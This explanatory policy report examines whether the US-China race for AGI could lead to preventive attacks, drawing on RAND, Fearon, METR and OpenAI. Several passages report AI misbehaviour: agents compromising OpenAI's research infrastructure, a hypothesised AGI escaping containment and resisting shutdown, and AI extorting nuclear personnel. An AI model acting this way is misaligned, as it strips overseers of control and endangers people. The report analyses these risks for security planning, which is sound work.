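# Avoiding armed conflict over artificial general intelligence: what is at stake for national security planners

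## What is the rivalry over AGI, and why does it concern defence planners?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks, including those that matter to economies and armed forces. Companies in the United States and China are working towards it. Some governments and analysts expect that the first state to have AGI will gain great military and economic power. That expectation concerns defence planners because it could lead a government to sabotage or attack a rival's AI programme, or to mistake an accident for the start of an attack. AGI need not exist for any of this to happen. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, which introduces a research initiative at the American policy institute RAND, Mitre and Predd call the threshold of AGI "unknown, potentially unknowable". They expect increasingly advanced AI to transform militaries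 and economies whether or not companies have crossed that threshold.

### The technology

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs or fieldmice. However, an executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), made "Super Intelligence" the US federal government's preferred term for AI of any kind, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). Some agencies still wrote "AI" in December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). An American document about "SI" may therefore be about an ordinary chatbot, and a foreign analyst could easily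 misread it. Below, superintelligence has only its older meaning.

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI. Most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. These data centres occupy fixed sites and need electricity, so they are harder to hide than software crossing a border. A government can therefore count the chips, embargo them or bomb the data centres that house them.

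An intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress that feeds on itself. AI systems help engineers write code and run experiments, which leads to better systems that give more help with the next generation. The same loop could extend to AI chip design and manufacturing capacity. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible in the work that coding agents do for AI developers. The main doubt they report is that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. In a 2023 survey they cite, 2,778 experts put the chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50 per cent, and many estimates have since moved to much earlier dates. For a defence ministry, the speed may matter more than the date, because an explosion might give rivals very little time to decide what to do, while a slow rise would give them years to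 adapt.

### The vocabulary of conflict

A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger, even though the rival is not about to attack. It launches a pre-emptive attack because it believes the rival is about to strike. Bombing a data centre now, for fear of what its owner could do in five years, would be preventive. Firing on missile launchers because their crews seem to be preparing a launch would be pre-emptive. Discussions of AI sometimes use "pre-emptive" for both, but the difference matters in practice because diplomats may have months to talk a government out of a preventive attack and only hours to head off a pre-emptive one.

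Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by making it expect failure or unacceptable consequences. Between nuclear powers, it depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack. Crisis stability exists when neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intended it. Rendall and colleagues note that a government might be quick to strike if it came to think that AI could find its hidden submarines, even if the fear were groundless.

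Arms control is an agreement between rivals to limit the development, possession or use of a military capability. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a test, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. Two governments can open a hotline without agreeing on what AGI is, but to limit AGI they would have to define it and find a way to verify each other's compliance. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, some contributors regard traditional arms control as altogether ill-suited to AGI.

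### Who is competing

Private companies do most of the AI development, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on the American side. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to *China is running multiple AI races*, a Brookings commentary from early that year. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax, which mostly let anyone download their models for free. They have less compute than the American companies but are not far behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ranked fourth among 189 models that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had compared, according to the Chinese commentator Zhou Li (周力, 2026) in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*.

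The two governments shape what these companies can do, mainly by controlling trade in chips. Washington restricts exports of the most advanced chips to China, though it has loosened the rules more than once, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 there under certain conditions. Beijing then limited imports of the H200 to protect its own chip industry.

Other states supply the hardware or house it. Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Zhou writes that cheap and plentiful electricity draws data centres to Quebec, France and the Nordic countries as well as to Texas. One example is the Dutch company Nebius's 75-megawatt centre in southern Finland, with room for 60,000 AI chips. Governments with no AGI programme of their own may therefore host part of someone else's.

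### Is China racing?

American politicians and executives often talk as though the race were under way. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote this recommendation, President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a call from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for measures that "slow geopolitical rivals". Winning AI does not necessarily mean reaching AGI, however. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) described the Trump administration as rather sceptical of AGI and more interested in keeping the world on American technology, but found that the administration still spoke of the contest with China as zero-sum.

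Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in written testimony in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers' goal is not to achieve AGI. State programmes promote the use of AI in factories, hospitals, schools and robots. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, found officials preoccupied with wide domestic use that they can monitor and steer. President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation and not one country's solo, which Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026) presented as a solemn declaration. In its proposals for global governance, China also resists AI that trains itself beyond human control, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026).

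Declarations of this kind are easy to make, and a government that was racing might make them too. Beijing's actions are better evidence. A state racing to build AGI would have a strong reason to buy every good chip on offer, but Beijing restricted foreign chips. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. But both observations also have a less innocent explanation. A government that expects a long contest might restrict foreign chips to build up its own supply, and a well-run secret programme would not be visible.

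The heads of two Chinese companies, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, both talk about AGI. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) reports that DeepSeek hopes at least to double the size of every department in pursuit of AGI, and that Zhipu intends to spend the proceeds of a share listing on the same goal. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and has the impression that Chinese firms now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. The Chinese industry's interest in cheap, efficient models does not prove a lack of ambition, since a shortage of chips leaves it little choice. Brookings attributes the approach partly to necessity and partly to policy.

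Chinese official writing has also begun to treat the intelligence explosion as a danger. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), which warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during such an explosion, and might even threaten human survival. It also blamed unnamed countries' export controls for eroding trust between the great powers. The article did not call for slowing down, and readers disagree about whether it signals a change of policy. A few days later Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI.

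On the public record, several Chinese companies want to develop AGI, but the Chinese government has not declared a goal of getting there first. This is much less than American talk of a race implies. That could soon change, however, and Rendall and colleagues consider it a serious possibility that China will decide to race after being told repeatedly that it is already in one.

### Five problems for national security

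Jim Mitre and Joel Predd set out the best-known list of what AGI could mean for defence in a RAND paper of February 2025. Mitre presented the list to a Senate subcommittee the following month in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He began by asking what the US government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 per cent of human programmers, "at the touch of a button".

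The first problem is a "wonder weapon", a decisive capability that appears suddenly. Mitre's example is an AI so good at finding holes in an enemy's cyber defences that its owner could launch a first cyber strike and leave the victim unable to retaliate in kind. The size and duration of such an advantage are disputed.

A systemic shift in power would be slower and perhaps more important. Military history suggests that adopting an invention well matters more than making it first, so the state that gains most from AGI might not be the one that built it. Mitre mentions the contest between forces that hide and forces that try to find them. If AGI helped armed forces find targets they now miss, countries that rely on concealment would become weaker relative to those with good sensors, whoever owned the original model.

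The third worry is that an AGI could act as a "malicious mentor", guiding someone without training through the steps of making a dangerous weapon, such as virulent malware. Mitre concedes that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building one, but points out that AI agents may eventually carry out some of the steps themselves.

The next concern is artificial entities with agency of their own. Mitre imagines an AGI with advanced programming skills that escapes the system containing it and operates across the internet, out of human control. If its goals differed from its designers', it might resist attempts to turn it off.

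The last problem, instability, can arise before any of the others. States and companies racing for dominance might cause the conflict their strength was meant to deter, as people feared during the nuclear arms race. According to Mitre, how readily a government acts depends on what it believes about AGI and its rival's intentions, as well as on actual capabilities. A false belief in an imminent wonder weapon could therefore be as dangerous as a true one. Governments are also poorly placed to correct such beliefs because, as Mitre remarked in a recorded version of the testimony, they are not developing the technology themselves.

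Mitre has warned that progress on one of these problems can make another worse, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk. A crash programme to get the wonder weapon first would alarm the rival and add to instability, and if it cut corners on safety, it would also make an uncontrolled artificial entity more likely. Locking the most capable models inside a few guarded sites would keep them from amateurs, but a foreign intelligence service might mistake the security and secrecy for signs of a military project. If planners gave each problem to a separate office, all five offices could do well on their own problems and still leave the country less safe.

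### Three dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in the race itself. One is losing, since at most one side can come first and it may not be the United States. Another is war. Racing would speed up the automation of warfare and shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, perhaps so much that some state hands nuclear launch decisions to a machine. It would also make the balance of power harder to judge. Nobody can count AI capabilities as they count aircraft, so both sides might enter a confrontation expecting to win, or one might fear that the balance was about to shift permanently.

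The third danger is losing control of AI. Developers do not yet know how to ensure that a very capable system pursues the goals they intend, and building AGI without solving that problem is faster than building it safely. A government that fears coming second therefore has a motive to build it before the problem is solved. Rendall and colleagues regard this as potentially the worst of the three dangers, because a superintelligence that escaped control could threaten human survival whichever country had built it.

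The dangers reinforce one another. A government would consider an attack because it feared being overtaken, or possibly because it feared that a rival was about to lose control of its AI. The rest of this report focuses on war and covers the other two dangers only where they affect a decision to fight.

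## Would the first state to build AGI gain a decisive advantage?

A decisive advantage is a lead large and lasting enough for one state to impose its will on its rivals. A government has far more reason to consider attacking a rival if it expects that rival to gain such an advantage than if it only expects to come second in a new industry. The argument for expecting one is that AI speeds up AI research and the leading state benefits first, so a small lead widens. That state could then use its better AI to break into enemy networks, design weapons and expand its economy before anyone else catches up. There is now fairly good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. There is much less reason to think that a lead would last, and the claim that the leading state could disarm a nuclear-armed rival is mostly conjecture.

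A lead can widen even if the follower never slows down. Rendall and colleagues quote an estimate by the researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade "seems likely" if companies keep scaling up AI without a collective agreement to slow down. If two states were six months apart and both progressing at this rate, ten times the old one, the follower would still reach every milestone six months after the leader. But in those six months the leader would make as much progress as once took five years. The value of that lead depends heavily on what the leader wants to do with it, because a five-year advantage matters more in cyber warfare than in shipbuilding.

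### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about fifteen of its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports the team's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on "well-specified tasks", which are tasks that a program or a language model can grade.

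The estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025 the company's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

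METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. Outsiders cannot check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it did so because the information could accelerate other developers. In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

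If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who took no part in the assessment, works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, the algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double the total rate of progress, or three times as fast if the two had contributed equally before. Better algorithms require both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model in which these matter equally, so that progress rises with the square root of each. With the same experimental compute, it then takes four times the labour to double progress on algorithms and nine times the labour to triple it. Because researchers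 make the easy discoveries first, Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report.

Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That depends on each gain in capability speeding up research further before ideas or experimental compute run short. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" in this area.

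OpenAI's figures are consistent with a fast but uneven change. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in August. Before June, the agents worked fewer total hours than the humans. OpenAI's November sequel estimates that in October agents succeeded unaided at 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent over the same period, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports for both groups. The agents did much better at monitoring training runs (79 per cent) than at writing the code that serves models to users (25 per cent). OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development, even though its heaviest users run up agent bills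 of as much as $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). In September, high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

That gap may matter a great deal for a runaway lead, because OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks as agents take over the rest. OpenAI reported in September that people still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents had completed successfully in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. A doubled pace at one leading company is reasonably well supported, and at that pace a six-month lead equals a year of progress at the old pace. A tenfold pace is possible, but nobody has yet observed it.

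### What could a leader do in cyberspace?

Cyber operations probably need less new hardware than any other use of a lead. OpenAI's September account contains two signs that AI is becoming dangerous in this field. By 20 July, the company had discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 7 August, it acted on preliminary evidence that its new Astra model might have cyber capabilities classed as critical under the company's safety framework.

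Neither sign proves that a model could break into a well-defended military network. In a war, the attacking state would face defenders who notice intrusions and disconnect machines. It would also have to do lasting damage once inside, which is a different task from getting in.

The political scientist James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, considers an AI that could find every enemy intrusion into its owner's systems while disabling the enemy's communications, sensors and targeting. Such an AI could greatly strengthen its owner's conventional forces, at least in the short run. Fearon does not know whether this is realistic, or whether a state could prepare such an attack without its enemy finding out. The advantage would be decisive only if the rival could not recover. The leading state would also have to act quickly, because defenders can use the same kind of model to find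 and close security holes.

### Why might a lead come to little?

A rival might steal the first state's AGI. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, cites RAND experts who found that frontier companies are years away from reliably defending themselves against sophisticated state attackers. OpenAI was reportedly hacked in 2023, and US prosecutors accused a Chinese national of stealing AI trade secrets from Google. Brundage concludes that other states will by default be close behind the United States, limited mainly by the compute they have for adapting and running AI. That limit is a large one, because a state that stole a model would still need chips to run it. If the leading state had enough chips to run a million copies, each doing the work of one programmer, a rival with a tenth of the chips might be able to run only 100,000.

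The leader may also have to pause its work for safety reasons. According to OpenAI's September account, the company shut down the service it used for training on 20 July, after learning of the agents' intrusion, and then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities led to further restrictions the following month. OpenAI's researchers moved most of the freed compute to other models, but the most advanced work slowed. A government with a narrow lead would face the same choice between safety and speed.

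Turning AI into military power takes longer still. Fearon imagines an AI that has a brilliant idea for making swarms of drones work together. Someone would still have to build factories for the drones, and then people in the armed forces, who disagree and hide information from one another, would have to make thousands of decisions about how to use them. Fearon suspects that the greatest military gains will go to whichever state can use AI to reform its defence industry, and that this ability depends more on government and society than on AI.

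AI may also be improving more slowly at work that is hard to define, such as running a military campaign or reorganising a shipyard. Chan and Huamani report METR's caution that the acceleration it found at Anthropic might not extend beyond well-specified tasks to these "messy" ones.

All this is good reason to expect delay, but it doesn't guarantee it. Institutions can change very quickly in wartime, and a sufficiently capable AI might take over some of the design, purchasing and management that now cause delays. Cyber weapons also require little factory production. But if the leading state needed even three or four years to equip its forces, its rivals could use that time to steal or copy its technology, or to prepare.

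### Could AI destroy a second-strike capability?

Against a nuclear-armed rival, even a long lead in conventional arms might not be decisive. Fearon points out that nuclear weapons make North Korea quite secure against invasion, even though it has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy. He compares serious conflicts between great powers in the past to a wrestling match, which the stronger and more skilful side won, and those between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can therefore prevail over a stronger one. Economic growth from AGI would not change this. To gain a decisive advantage, the state with AGI would have to be able to destroy its rival's nuclear forces before they could fire, or stop nearly everything they fired.

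Countries without nuclear weapons lack this protection, and so does territory that a nuclear power does not regard as vital. Fearon accepts that the first military to exploit AGI might seize such land, much as Azerbaijan used drones to help conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He also worries that AGI could help China target US forces better at the start of an attack on Taiwan. On the whole, he expects AGI to help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to expose themselves when they cross ground.

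Submarines carrying nuclear missiles are the usual example of a force that can survive a first strike. Some fear that AI could make the oceans "transparent" by combining faint signals from many sensors. Fearon answers that an attacker would have to find and destroy several submarines at about the same time, along with every other nuclear weapon the rival could use. He relies on RAND's Edward Geist, who argued in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that combining this much sensor data may be computationally intractable, even with quantum computers. Decoys can make the problem harder still. Fearon also repeats a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no rival could hunt them, though no navy could move them there at short notice.

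Road-mobile missile launchers are easier to see than submarines because satellites can photograph them, but they can hide among other vehicles, under cover or in tunnels. Fearon notes that not even a superintelligence could predict a choice a general makes by tossing coins in a private room. A launcher crew could choose its route this way. A random route does not help if the enemy never loses sight of the launcher, so decoys and cover probably matter more than unpredictability.

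Having more targets to destroy also makes complete success less likely. Suppose that a country has 200 submarines, launchers, bombers and bunkers, and that an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying them all is only about 13 per cent. Even at 99.9 per cent per target, there is almost a one-in-five chance that something survives. In reality the failures would not be independent. A software fault could ruin the whole attack, and a breakthrough in sensing could expose every submarine. But Fearon's main point is that the attacker could not know the odds, because nobody can rehearse such an attack against the real enemy.

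A perfect missile defence would have the same effect as a perfect first strike, and Fearon thinks it would be even harder to achieve. The other side can add decoys, or hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably. It can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances, apparently in part because it is concerned about American missile defences. Fearon suggests that, in the extreme case, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs.

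A partial first strike and a partial defence would work better together than alone. If an attack destroyed 950 of 1,000 warheads and missile defence stopped 90 per cent of the rest, five would still get through. Most governments would regard the loss of up to five cities as a catastrophe. Fearon thinks leaders would rarely consider a first strike worth that risk, though he does not rule out a reckless one.

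Attacks on command systems are perhaps the most worrying of the four possibilities, because they depend least on new sensors and weapons. An attacker would not have to find the submarines if it could stop the order to fire from reaching them. Fearon expects that physically separating nuclear systems from outside networks, known as air-gapping, would block most such attacks. Where crews must communicate by radio, they could combine strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. He adds that cutting communications would work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. But his argument depends on every government having air-gapped its systems "thoroughly and rigorously", and he concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort the people inside the system.

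Uncertainty about cyberattacks could make war either less or more likely. Fearon thinks it might slightly favor peace, because a commander who can't be sure his own systems are clean has less confidence in any complicated operation. Rendall and colleagues warn that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its forces. Both could happen in the same crisis if one side were wary of starting a war and the other overconfident.

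On balance, Fearon's technical argument is stronger. An attacker needs nearly everything to work the first time, whereas the defender needs only a few weapons to survive and has many cheap ways to make that more likely. His argument is weaker on timing, because a state can print code tables or build decoys fairly quickly but needs many years to build new submarines. If AI suddenly made an existing force easier to find, there could be a dangerous interval before countermeasures were ready, and Fearon himself says that time lags could matter.

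Some of the countermeasures would be dangerous. Missiles programmed in advance to fly without further contact would be safe from cyberattack, but nobody could call them back. A government that found a foreign nuclear device hidden in one of its ports would probably still feel threatened if it was told the device was there only for deterrence. Fearon acknowledges that the race to restore a secure second strike could increase risks as well as costs.

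A false belief in such a breakthrough could also be dangerous, as with Mitre's wonder weapon. Brundage writes that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Fearon thinks a deliberate attack is unlikely outside a crisis, and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. His argument that nuclear weapons would survive therefore helps to prevent war only if governments accept it. Each defence ministry needs someone who can make that case to a frightened leader, using details of the country's forces that outside scholars don't have.

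### Would faster development make war more or less likely?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a quick arrival of AGI could make governments' beliefs more accurate. She thinks the main danger lies in the long period before AGI, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. Under such uncertainty, one state's efforts to protect itself look threatening to others, who respond in kind. She compares this period with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

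Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. She sees it more as a forecasting tool than as a weapon. A government could use it to predict how a rival might interpret a blockade or what sanctions would do to its own economy. Rival states could build separate systems and agree only on common ways to test them and present the results, so that their leaders at least began a crisis with similar expectations. Kreps admits that such a system could repeat flawed assumptions or mislead leaders who trust it too much.

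Brundage thinks speed is a large part of the problem, because companies and countries that fear falling behind cut corners. He writes that outside testers used to have many months with some new models before release, but now typically get days or weeks. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow the company to relax its safeguards if others do. He also doubts that governments would have time to adjust. The Cold War became more stable only after years of developing ideas such as mutually assured destruction and building contacts between the American and Soviet militaries. Progress in AI could change the strategic situation completely within weeks or months.

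They also expect very different timelines. In 2025, Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. On Kreps's timetable, the dangerous period would be very long, which explains why she wants to shorten it. If Brundage is right, it will be short whatever governments do, and the question is whether they can prepare in time.

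Kreps also assumes a moderate amount of transparency, such as published test results and visible use of compute, but concedes that a state might refuse to provide it if secrecy seemed to offer an edge. So far, faster progress has not brought much clarity. Anthropic withheld the most informative evidence of its acceleration because it might help competitors, as one would expect in a close race. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest survey of public models, finds that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. However, Anthropic did give METR access, and OpenAI has chosen to publish figures about its own research, so companies can evidently disclose a good deal while moving fast if they want to.

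Brundage and Kreps are closer on this point than the titles of their papers suggest, since Brundage also wants outsiders to be able to check what developers are doing. On present evidence, he is right that speed encourages developers to cut corners. But neither speeding up nor slowing down would by itself provide the visibility that Kreps needs. If governments slowed the race but kept their secrets, they would only prolong the uncertainty that worries her.

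## Why might a state attack to stop a rival's AI programme?

A government might attack because it expects to be much weaker later and thinks it can still prevent that now. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, calls preventive attack the pathway to conflict "most relevant to the AGI race". This could happen even if the attacker is not aggressive by nature and the rival's AI has not malfunctioned. A promise by the rival to behave well might not prevent an attack, since nobody could enforce it once the balance of power had shifted. It is much more doubtful whether this fear would outweigh the risk of fighting a nuclear power.

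### Why do states fight when they could bargain?

War destroys things that both sides want. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why two governments that know this don't agree on a settlement instead of fighting. Suppose they dispute a territory worth 100, the first state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and the war would do damage worth 10 to each of them. The first state can expect 50 from fighting (60 less 10) and the second 30 (40 less 10). Any settlement that gives the first state between 50 and 70 leaves both at least as well off as a war would. Such a range exists as long as war does damage and the states can divide what they are fighting over, so a theory of war has to explain why they fail to settle within it.

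Fearon gave two main answers. One is that governments know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and have reasons to bluff. A state with an exceptionally good AI cyber weapon, for example, could not demonstrate it without helping the rival find and close the security holes the weapon exploits. The rival might then reject a settlement that it would have accepted had it known how good the weapon was.

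Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even if both governments know all the facts. A rising state cannot reliably promise not to use its future strength, so a bargain that both states would prefer to war may fail. Fearon noticed a related problem with strategic territory, where a concession changes the balance of power. The same is true of compute, because a state that gave up chips to reassure its rival would be in a weaker position at the next negotiation.

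Robert Powell developed this account in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), arguing that bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far and so fast that the rising state cannot compensate its rival in time. The two states can adjust their bargain every year if the shift takes decades, but if it takes months, the rising state would have to compensate its rival for all its future losses at once, and it may not have enough to offer.

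### A worked example

Suppose two equally strong states dispute something worth 1 this year and 9 over all later years, or 10 in total. One of them is about to decline. If it fights now, it can expect half of the total, minus 1 for losses from the war, which leaves 4. If it keeps the peace, the rising state can offer it all of this year's 1, but from next year the rising state will be strong enough to limit it to 20 per cent of the remaining 9, which is 1.8. Peace is therefore worth at most 2.8 to the declining state, so it attacks.

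Both states could do better by making a deal than by going to war. If the declining state received this year's 1 and a third of the future, it would have 4, the same as from war. The rising state would have 6, compared with 4 after a war that also cost it 1, so it would gladly sign. But the declining state knows that next year the rising state could break the deal and take 80 per cent of the future, or 7.2. No division of the total of 10 can give the declining state the 4 it can get by fighting now and the rising state the 7.2 it can get by waiting.

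Higher costs or more doubt about the future can reverse the decision:

| Situation | Value of attacking | Value of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future share will certainly fall to 20 per cent, and war costs 1 | 4 | 2.8 | Attack |
| The same fall is certain, but war costs 5 | 0 | 2.8 | Wait |
| War costs 1, but there is only a 30 per cent chance of the fall, and otherwise the state keeps half | 4 | 4.69 | Wait |

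In the last case, the state can expect an average of 41 per cent of the future, or 3.69, on top of this year's 1. With a war cost of 1, it would attack only if it thought the chance of the fall was above about 56 per cent. Two governments with the same intelligence reports could easily disagree about whether the risk was that high.

A rival chooses to build AGI, and might choose differently if it expected to be attacked. The example leaves this out, treating the shift in power as something that happens on its own, like population growth. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro model the rival's choice in *Known Unknowns* (2014). In their model, the threat of preventive war deters a military investment that everyone can see, so peace prevails. If a state can hide the investment, it may hope to finish a weapon before its rival finds out, and the rival may attack without proof that a weapon is coming.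 The more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that was not arming. They illustrate this with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. AI development seems closer to the hidden case, since a foreign government can see a data centre from a satellite but not what its owner is training there.

### When would AGI give a state enough reason to attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply this reasoning to AGI. They conclude from three scenarios that the probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the RAND version's four main variables: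 the expected shift in the balance of power, the effectiveness of preventive strategies, their costs, and how inevitable conflict with the rival appears.

AGI could differ most from earlier technologies in how much it shifts power between states. Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for the first state to develop it. Slow diffusion makes an attack less likely, because a state that is behind still has time to catch up. In the worked example, the declining state waits if it expects to keep more than a third of the future, so AGI would have to severely damage its position before war looked worthwhile. Mueller writes that enthusiasts expect AGI to provide irresistible offensive power, invulnerability to attack, explosive growth,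 and tools for manipulating a rival's political system. A ruling party that cares above all about staying in power might fear such manipulation as much as an invasion.

There is little evidence that a lead would last (see the previous section), but leaders may act on their expectations rather than the evidence. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from this that experts who convince governments that AGI will transform the world may be making an attack more likely. Clark does not think it settles the matter to say, as most people would, that governments should be told anyway.

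Leaders who expect the worst must still believe that force would prevent it. Suppose that a successful strike is worth the same 4 as before, and that a failed one is worth 1.8, which is the 2.8 of peace minus the cost of 1. Striking is then better than waiting only if the chance of success is above about 45 per cent. Burdette and Demelash think much depends on how developers reach AGI. If they need enormous data centres, a few sites may be critical, and dispersing, hardening and duplicating those sites would make an attack less useful. Rendall and colleagues doubt that eliminating a rival's AI programme would be feasible and are unsure whether cyberattacks would suffice. Mueller considers the American AI sector hard to attack effectively because it is large and diverse. Most attacks would probably only delay a programme. A delay of a few months might be enough for a state that was about to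 reach AGI itself, but would do little for one that was years behind.

An attack's consequences for the attacker depend mainly on how the victim responds. An open missile strike on American or Chinese data centres could start a major war. A covert operation might have few downsides for the attacker, and Mueller points out that a state then has little reason not to try it, even if the chance of success is tiny. So although Burdette and Demelash give a low probability for war, that doesn't mean that sabotage is improbable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) even propose, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, making the threat of sabotage a standing deterrent.

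Finally, a stronger rival is only dangerous if it would use its strength. The fourth variable therefore covers excessive demands as well as war, since a government might fear that a rival with AGI would dictate terms to it without fighting. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900 without a war, partly because British leaders came to see a conflict with the United States as avoidable. Relations between the United States and China are much worse than British-American relations were then. But Mueller finds it odd that people who predict dramatic changes in technology often assume that this hostility will stay the same. He notes that both countries will probably have new leaders before AGI arrives.

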